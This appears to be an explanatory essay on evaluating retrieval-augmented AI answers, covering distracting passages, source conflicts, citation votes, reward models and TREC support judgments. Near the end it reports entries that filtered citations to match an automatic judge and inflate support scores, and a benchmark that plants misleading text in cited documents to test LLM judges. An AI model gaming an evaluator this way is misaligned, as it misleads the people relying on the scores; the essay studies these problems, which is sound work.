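A passage on the right subject can make an assistant's answer worse. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) call a passage distracting if it is closely related to the question but doesn't contain the answer. If the question is about the colour of Napoleon's horse, for example, a passage on the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse is distracting. They took real Google queries with short factual answers, gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, and added other passages around it.

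Given only the right passage, Llama 2 answered 56 per cent of questions correctly. Placing one distracting passage before the right one reduced accuracy to 43 per cent, and placing 18 there reduced it to 38 per cent. Random passages on unrelated subjects seemed to help. Accuracy rose to 59 per cent with 14 of them, and in a more realistic test with ordinary search results, they improved accuracy by up to 35 per cent.

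*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and found the same harm from distracting passages. It traced the benefit of random passages largely to the set-up, which cut answers off after 15 tokens (words or parts of words) and asked for a special code if no passage contained the answer. There, Llama 3 scored 15 per cent with the right passage alone, because it mostly wrote blanks and placeholder text. Adding 12 random passages raised its score to 69 per cent. With a simpler prompt and room for 100 tokens, it scored 87 per cent with the right passage alone and 85 per cent with 14 random ones added. Other recent models also showed little or no benefit from random passages.

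Irrelevant passages still distract newer models. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how distracting a passage is by showing it to a model on its own and recording the probability that the model answers instead of declining. They then surrounded one relevant passage with four weak or four strong distractors. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy was 88 per cent with the weak distractors and 79 per cent with the strong ones, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 90 and 84 per cent. Measures like nDCG give both sets the same score because they treat all irrelevant passages alike, which suits people, who can usually skip an irrelevant result.

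The researchers propose replacing relevance labels with a measure of usefulness to the model:

usefulness = R × (1 - probability that the model declines to answer)

R is 1 if the passage contains the information needed for the answer and -1 if it doesn't. In a test on five sets of questions, the best five of 25 passages were picked for each question, either by ordinary relevance or by this measure. With this measure, Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers fell from 9.5 to 3.0 per cent, its correct answers rose from 78.4 to 80.2 per cent, and it declined to answer more often. R came from a model that had seen the correct answers, which a working search engine wouldn't have, so these figures show what better selection could achieve.

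On a question like the colour of Napoleon's horse, the user and the model's developers want the same answer, and removing a passage about Joséphine's horse helps both. On a contested question, someone must first decide which answer counts as correct. Suppose that a passage reporting a higher cancer risk makes the model answer 90 per cent of the time. Its usefulness is 0.9 if the answer key says "yes", but -0.9 if the key says "no", because the passage then counts as a distractor and scores lower the more convincing it is. The researchers limit their claims to questions with specific, verifiable answers, and the score's dependence on the key is a good reason to respect that limit.

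In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) define a passage's usefulness to a model as the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without any passage. They compared four models on six sets of questions. Each model did best with the passages that were useful to it by this definition. Passages chosen for another model helped less, and passages that people had chosen were often second best. They compare choosing passages for a particular model to personalised web search, where the same result can help one user and not another.

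Under their definition, a passage has no value if the model can already answer correctly without it. The patient leaflet would therefore have no value for an assistant that can already warn that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together. The daughter might still want the leaflet, to check the advice or show it to her father. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passages can also support trust and fact-checking, but leave this for later work.

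Comparing scores with and without a passage can also overstate how much the passage helps. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) tested a model that reads passages in compressed form, measuring word overlap with the correct answer. The model scored 19.4 without a passage, 24.8 with a passage retrieved for a different question, and 29.9 with the passage retrieved for the question being asked. About half of the 10.5-point gain therefore didn't depend on having the passage retrieved for that question.

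Some researchers use only models to judge passages. In *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o rated passages from 1 to 5 according to how another OpenAI model, o1, had used them in its reasoning, and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings. In this line of work, "useful" mostly means that a passage helps a particular model match an answer key. This definition benefits users who want only that answer from the source.

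### What to do when sources conflict

For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 queries with about nine Google results each. Two annotators read the results and decided whether and how they conflicted, discussed their disagreements, and passed the case to a third for review. The researchers specified how an assistant should respond to each type of conflict:

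| Type | Queries | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise each side neutrally |
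| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | Give the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source |

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode responded as expected to 74 to 83 per cent of queries in the other categories, but to only 36 per cent of those with conflicting opinions or research. Its typical mistakes were to give only one side, or to give several but strongly favour one. Its score on these queries rose to 73 per cent when it first had to identify the type of conflict, and to 88 per cent when the researchers told it the type. Having to identify the type slightly lowered its score on queries without a conflict.

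These gains show that the model can follow a policy once it knows which one applies. Choosing the type is harder, and the best model agreed with the annotators only 65 per cent of the time. People could also disagree about the type. Sources count as complementary if one person could reasonably accept all of them. Wan and colleagues print a "yes" passage on aspartame from a health news site, which says a study found a 13 per cent higher cancer risk among heavy users of artificial sweeteners. Their "no" passage, from Reuters, mentions what is almost certainly the same study and adds that the study couldn't prove aspartame was the cause. A careful reader could accept both, so the assistant should combine them. But if a reader takes "linked to" to mean "causes", the passages conflict and the assistant should summarise a debate. A developer who labelled the first passage misinformation would have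 the assistant ignore it.

Other researchers have the model choose between conflicting answers. In one prompt, *ConflictScore* (2026) gives a model contradictory documents and instructs it to "choose the most reliable answer" from two options and reply with a single letter, so the model can't report a dispute. Another prompt lists the quality, recency and credibility of sources as things to consider, but doesn't rank these criteria.

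The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) rank official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, companies and personal blogs. An assistant can also pass by honestly stating that the evidence is too weak to decide. The researchers trained a reward model to apply these and other rules on a seven-point scale, then used it to train an assistant to write answers from fixed sets of passages. A separate model, grading by the same rules, gave the answers an average score of 2.83 before this training and 4.19 after it. The assistant learned to follow the rules better, but the experiment doesn't test whether regulatory documents should rank first.

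Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the sources in an answer were independent. They examined 256 answers that had passed a check for correctness, all from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. A third of the answers cited several web pages that went back to one origin, such as a press release. These citations would look like independent confirmation to a user.

### One question, three policies

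Suppose the search engine finds six passages for the question about aspartame, but the assistant can read only three before it answers. Passages A and D resemble the two that Wan and colleagues print. The other four passages and all the scores are invented.

| Passage | Match score | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A. Health news site | 0.95 | A study found a 13% higher cancer risk |
| B. Diet blog | 0.93 | Retells A |
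| C. Local newspaper | 0.90 | Reports the same study |
| D. News agency | 0.84 | Sweetener and drinks makers criticise a cancer agency's review |
| E. Food regulator | 0.78 | Aspartame is safe in permitted amounts |
| F. Cancer agency | 0.71 | Aspartame possibly causes cancer |

Three simple policies would lead to different answers:

| Policy | Passages | Likely answer | Value choice |
|---|---|---|---|
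| Best match | A, B, C | Yes, with a 13% higher risk | The wording of the query and the labellers' idea of a match decide what counts |
| Most authoritative source | E, F, A | Safe in permitted amounts, though one agency lists it as a possible cause | Official judgments count for more than single studies, and some officials count for more than others |
| A spread of views | A, D, F | Experts and industry disagree | Each view that the designers recognise deserves a place |

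The best-match policy rewards publishers who write pages to fit popular questions, although it looks the most neutral because nobody has to rank institutions or list opinions. Here it gives all three places to one study. Removing near-copies would help, as long as the software could recognise that A and C report the same research in different words.

The authoritative policy uses Zhao's order and breaks ties by match score. It ranks the food regulator above the cancer agency, but the two answer different questions. The agency considers whether a substance could cause cancer at all, and the regulator considers whether the amounts people consume are safe. Someone who drinks a can of diet cola a week probably wants the regulator's view, but someone who wants to avoid every possible carcinogen may prefer the agency's, so a fixed order can't serve both. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions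 is generally good, but they warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people may know more than officials about some subjects. They conclude that no ranking of sources is perfect for every context.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses eight measures, including relevance, accuracy, objectivity, freshness and authority, to rate the pages that AI search tools cite. Anyone who adds such measures together must decide how far a page's freshness can make up for a lack of authority.

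Designers who want a spread of views must decide which views to include and which sources should represent them. The policy in the table takes the best match for each view, so trade groups with a financial interest argue that aspartame is safe, though the food regulator would make a stronger case. Giving each view equal space could make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a scientific consensus. Giving space in proportion to the number of pages would reward repetition, since three of the six pages here depend on one study.

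The assistant could also ask what the user wants to know, or describe the dispute and let her decide. Wan and colleagues mention both options and note that users may not be comfortable with a model "choosing" which source to trust for them.

### Relevance for a stated use

Instructions to assessors can state what the passages are for. Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues (2026), in *NeuCLIRTech*, describe a test collection of nearly 400,000 abstracts of Chinese academic papers. Twenty-two graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher wrote topics from their own fields and judged the abstracts themselves. They had to imagine writing the related-work section of a paper, the part that discusses earlier research, and decide whether they would read each paper in order to cite it:

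| Judgment | Grade |
|---|---|
| Would definitely read the paper | 3 |
| Would read it given enough time, with little confidence that it would be worth citing | 1 |
| Unlikely to read it, or nothing related to the topic | 0 |

This purpose settles several choices in the aspartame example. A researcher writing about sweeteners and cancer would need to cite a study even if its conclusion was probably wrong, so evidence on both sides would get a 3. The diet blog would get a 0, because the researcher would cite the original study instead. A parent choosing drinks for a child's party might want only the regulator's advice.

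The assessors weren't actually writing these papers, so they could have misjudged what they would need. But unlike most hired assessors, they chose their own topics and knew the fields. The collection has 110 queries and 35,962 judgments, enough to compare rankers on this use.

Some of the rankers that Lawrie and colleagues tested were trained on MS MARCO, a large set of Bing queries and labelled passages. These rankers had learned to find what satisfies a short web query, but the test scored them on finding what belongs in a related-work section. A low score could mean that a ranker handled technical Chinese badly, or that it had learned a different standard of relevance.

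## How answers with citations are judged

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied which answers users prefer when assistants write from retrieved passages. The researchers added a search tab to Chatbot Arena, where visitors typed a question, read answers with clickable citations from two anonymous assistants, and could vote for either one, call a tie or reject both. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. The models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI.

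Like the researchers who graded references for Cranfield II, these voters were judging answers to their own questions. Only 19 per cent of the questions asked for a single fact, so there was often no answer key. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the voter 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They probably disagreed partly because some voters knew things about their own needs that the experts couldn't, and partly because other voters clicked carelessly.

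### Votes for citations

The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for differences in features between the two answers, to find out which features voters rewarded. A positive coefficient means that people tended to vote for the answer with more of that feature. The last column converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer wins when it is one unit ahead on that feature and otherwise equal. The units are normalised, so one unit is not one link.

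| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims to which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 | 57% |
| Citations of technology sites | 0.073 | 52% |
| Citations of blogs and community sites | 0.061 | 52% |
| Citations of social media | 0.057 | 51% |
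| Citations of Wikipedia | -0.071 | 48% |

Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, though there may have been too few to detect one. The preference for citations was strongest when people asked for analysis and disappeared when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

These correlations don't prove that irrelevant links won votes. An answer that makes more claims has more chances to cite an irrelevant page, and voters may have liked the extra claims. Longer answers also have room for more citations, so length may explain part of the citation effect. A controlled experiment could show different people the same text with good, bad or no citations. Miroyan and colleagues call for more controlled work, and their closest test compared votes in two tabs. In the ordinary chat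 tab, with citations hidden, a Gemini model with web search got 26 per cent of the votes against 28 per cent for the same model without it. In the search tab, where citations were visible, searching models beat the non-searching one by 40 per cent to 29, but the questions and most of the opponents were also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing citations.

The labels for the citations are also imperfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a version of which was competing in the arena, split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compared each claim with the cited page. It could choose "support", "contradict" or "irrelevant", with no option for partial support. When the researchers read some of the cases labeled irrelevant, they found invented connections, but also inferences that went only slightly beyond the source and that a voter could reasonably accept.

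The preferences about sources were weaker and may have little to do with trust. The technology category includes GitHub and Stack Overflow, where a programmer is more likely to find a fix than in an encyclopedia. The researchers noticed that when rejected answers cited Wikipedia, the articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. One voter who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages.

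### What a reward model would learn from the votes

An ordinary reward model takes the question and the answer as input, but not the cited pages, so it can't distinguish a supporting link from an irrelevant one. If trained on these votes, it would learn to give higher scores to longer answers with more links, and adding more votes wouldn't correct this bias.

Training an assistant against a reward model built from these votes could turn a mild preference into a strong tendency. At a drift-penalty strength of 0.1, a score gap of 0.27 could make one of two answers that were equally likely before training about 15 times as likely as the other. An irrelevant link is also easier to produce than one that supports the claim. These effects are predictions, because Miroyan and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the votes. They suggest combining the votes with separate checks of whether citations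 match the claims.

### Reward models that read the sources

A reward model that reads the retrieved passages along with the answer must still learn how to use them. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models trained on general preference data and found that they were especially bad at recognising a proper refusal. When one model, Skywork 8B, compared a truthful statement that the passages didn't contain the answer with an invented answer, it scored the refusal higher only 8 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent. It had learned from its training data to prefer answers that look informative, which is usually a good rule when there are no sources to check.

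Coman and colleagues built a small set of preference pairs for sourced answers:

1. They took Bing queries from MS MARCO that had an answer, and replaced the short passages with the full web pages.
2. If they couldn't find the page for a passage that contributed to the answer, they relabelled the query as unanswerable. These cases are hard because the remaining pages are often on the right subject, though a few may still have contained the answer.
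3. Several open language models wrote answers from the pages.
4. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each answer addressed the query, whether the pages supported its facts, and whether it declined when it should.
5. For answerable queries, the preferred answer was relevant and supported, and the rejected one failed on at least one of these. For unanswerable queries, the preferred answer declined and the rejected one tried to answer.

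RAGferee trains reward models on 4,000 pairs and tests them on ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark that Xu, Bansal and colleagues introduced in *Does Context Matter?* (2025). The table compares the largest RAGferee model with the best general-purpose reward model, a version of Skywork trained on 80,000 pairs. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| What the model had to prefer | Skywork 27B | RAGferee 24B |
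|---|---|---|
| A refusal, when the sources lack the answer | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| An answer, when the sources contain it | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| The more faithful answer to a question | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| The more complete answer to a question | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| The more complete summary | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| The more concise answer to a question | 43.5% | 76.5% |
| All eight tests | 59.7% | 75.2% |

RAGferee models trained without the web pages scored only 52 to 57 per cent overall, so most of the gain came from learning to use the sources.

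The result reversed on another benchmark for sourced answers, *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), which covers fine-grained citation and conflicting sources, among other things. General reward models scored 67 to 74 per cent and the RAGferee models 59 to 63. Coman and colleagues blame the benchmark, whose pairs are entirely synthetic. They have some evidence, because hiding the sources lowered the general models' scores by only about 4 points and raised the RAGferee models' scores. But the RAGferee labels have a similar weakness, because they came from DeepSeek-V3 and nobody compared them with human judgments. The RAGferee models may therefore have learned one language model's criteria for a good sourced answer.

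### How the order of criteria picks the winner

According to the RAGferee project, a good sourced answer is faithful to the sources, relevant to the question, complete and concise, and it declines when the sources are insufficient. These criteria often conflict. Xu, Bansal and colleagues settle conflicts with a fixed order. A judge first decides whether declining was right, then prefers the more faithful answer, then the more complete, and finally the more concise.

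Suppose the assistant has found the warfarin leaflet, which in this version tells readers to stop the ibuprofen, ring the clinic and watch for black stools. It could give the daughter any of three answers:

| Answer | Faithful to the leaflet | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stop the ibuprofen and ring the clinic | Yes | Lowest | Shortest |
| B. The same, and watch for black stools | Yes | Higher | Longer |
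| C. The same as B, and go to hospital if he hits his head | No, the leaflet doesn't mention this | Highest | Longest |

B wins if the judge puts faithfulness first, then completeness, then concision. A wins if concision comes before completeness, and C wins if completeness comes first. C's extra advice is sound, since a head injury is more dangerous for someone on warfarin. Even whether the assistant should refuse depends on how the judge reads the question. The leaflet is enough if the daughter is asking what to do, but not if she wants to know how much danger two tablets have put her father in.

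Xu, Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the order depends on the priorities of whoever runs the system. They justify their own order partly with a McKinsey survey in which 63 per cent of respondents named inaccuracy as the greatest risk in their organisations' use of generative AI. That is a good reason for a company to put faithfulness first, but the daughter might prefer the advice about head injuries.

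### Does the passage support the sentence?

Faithfulness seems the easiest criterion to check, because a judge needs only the sentence and the passage it cites. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) tested this check in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, using answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. For each sentence, NIST's assessors and GPT-4o read the first passage cited and chose full support, partial support or no support. Checking only the first citation saved money, but it undervalues sentences that combine facts from two sources.

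Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Precision is the average score over cited passages, and recall is the average score over sentences. If an answer has two fully supported sentences, one partially supported and one without a citation, its precision is 2.5/3, or 0.83, and its recall is 2.5/4, or 0.63.

On 22 of the questions, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. They agreed with GPT-4o on 56 per cent of 6,742 sentences (kappa about 0.33). That is no better than is typical when people judge relevance, although this task seems much more factual. The assessors found no support for 35 per cent of the sentences, while GPT-4o found none for 18 per cent. On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72 per cent. Some of the rise could be due to anchoring, as in the UMBRELA study. The two sets of labels still ranked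 the systems similarly, with tau above 0.79 throughout.

Another person then re-judged 537 of the disagreements. When the assessors had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o's label 51 per cent of the time and with the NIST assessor's 31 per cent, and otherwise chose the remaining label. When the assessors had seen GPT-4o's labels, the figures were 52 and 37 per cent.

Many of the assessors' mistakes were oversights. One answer about Taylor Swift's relationships included the claim that she and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both ages, but the assessor marked it as no support. Assessors also sometimes accepted a claim that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already believed it. GPT-4o made different errors, such as treating police and security specialists as the same or overlooking the end of a sentence.

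A few disagreements were about the standard for support. One answer stated that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the cited passage described this feeling about only one partner, John Mayer. GPT-4o labelled this partial support. Thakur and colleagues list that as a mistake and call full support correct, but GPT-4o's label is defensible because the passage doesn't support the claim for more than one partner. A rule on whether a single example can support a general claim would have settled the disagreement.

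The check shows that NIST's labels are not a reliable answer key for single sentences. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o's labels are reliable, because only one person did the check and it covered only disagreements, so it could not catch errors that GPT-4o and the assessors shared. Llama 3.1 405B judged the same disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o even more often than that person did. This may be partly because language models apply the same standard, and not only because they can judge well.

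### Support and usefulness in TREC 2025

For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues report support scores from NIST's assessors and from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 17 questions. The model was again more generous to nearly every system and ranked them in much the same order. On 22 questions, assessors also checked how many essential facts each answer included. Language models had drafted the list of facts from relevant documents, and assessors had edited it. These are some of the results:

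| System | Support (precision) | Essential facts included | Subtopics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 6% | 16% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 19% | 40% |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.48 | 29% | 57% |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 39% | 70% |
| uema2lab_base | 0.07 | 27% | 53% |

The system with the best-supported sentences ranked last of 20 systems for essential facts. Judging by its name, it probably copied text rather than generating it with a language model, and copied sentences are easy to support. The system that ranked first for essential facts had a support score of only 0.36. The last row shows that poor support doesn't guarantee a fuller answer.

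Systems can also raise an automatic support score without satisfying people. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes entries that filtered their citations before submission. One test was a sister track on cited multilingual reports, which used an automatic judge (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026). There, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and every filtered version scored at least 0.97. In the main track, NIST's assessors gave the different versions scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The filter worked much like the automatic judge, so the judge accepted nearly all the citations that remained. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, built a benchmark to catch such problems. It runs LLM judges on new TREC answers before human labels exist, and organisers can insert misleading text into the cited documents to test whether it misleads the judges.

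### Three questions in one score

A vote or reward for a sourced answer can combine three separate questions:

| Question | What someone can check, given a stated standard | What remains a value choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source support the claim? | Whether the passage contains or implies it | How much inference to allow, and what partial support is worth |
| Does the source deserve trust? | Who wrote it, what evidence it gives, whether anyone has retracted it | Which kinds of evidence and institution should count most |
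| Does the answer serve this user? | Whether it meets the need she describes, and whether it helped | Whose needs come first when one answer must serve many people |

Whether a cited source supports a claim is the easiest question to check, yet TREC's assessors still made many mistakes on it. Judges can check whether a source is trustworthy once somebody has written down the criteria. Whether an answer serves the user is the hardest question for a hired judge, who would have to ask the user. Even the user may be wrong, if she is pleased with confident advice that turns out to be harmful.

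An answer can meet the criteria for support and trust and still fail the user. In one of Xu and Bansal's examples, a user asks which team has the first pick in the NBA draft "this year", and the retrieved text is about 2015. The preferred answer is the Minnesota Timberwolves, because the text supports it. A user who asked in 2026 would get an answer that is accurate and well sourced for 2015 but doesn't tell them who has the first pick in 2026.

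Developers often merge such judgments anyway. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes the usual training reward for sourced answers as a weighted sum of a citation score and a correctness score. If two of the TREC systems were scored this way, with equal weights for support and essential facts, no-llm-refined would score (0.84 + 0.06)/2, or 0.45, and Kun-Third would score (0.36 + 0.39)/2, or 0.38. No-llm-refined ranks higher whenever support gets more than about 41 per cent of the weight, even though it left out 94 per cent of the essential facts. Neither the support score nor the essential-facts score measures whether the sources deserve trust, so a system could do well on both by accurately quoting an unreliable website.
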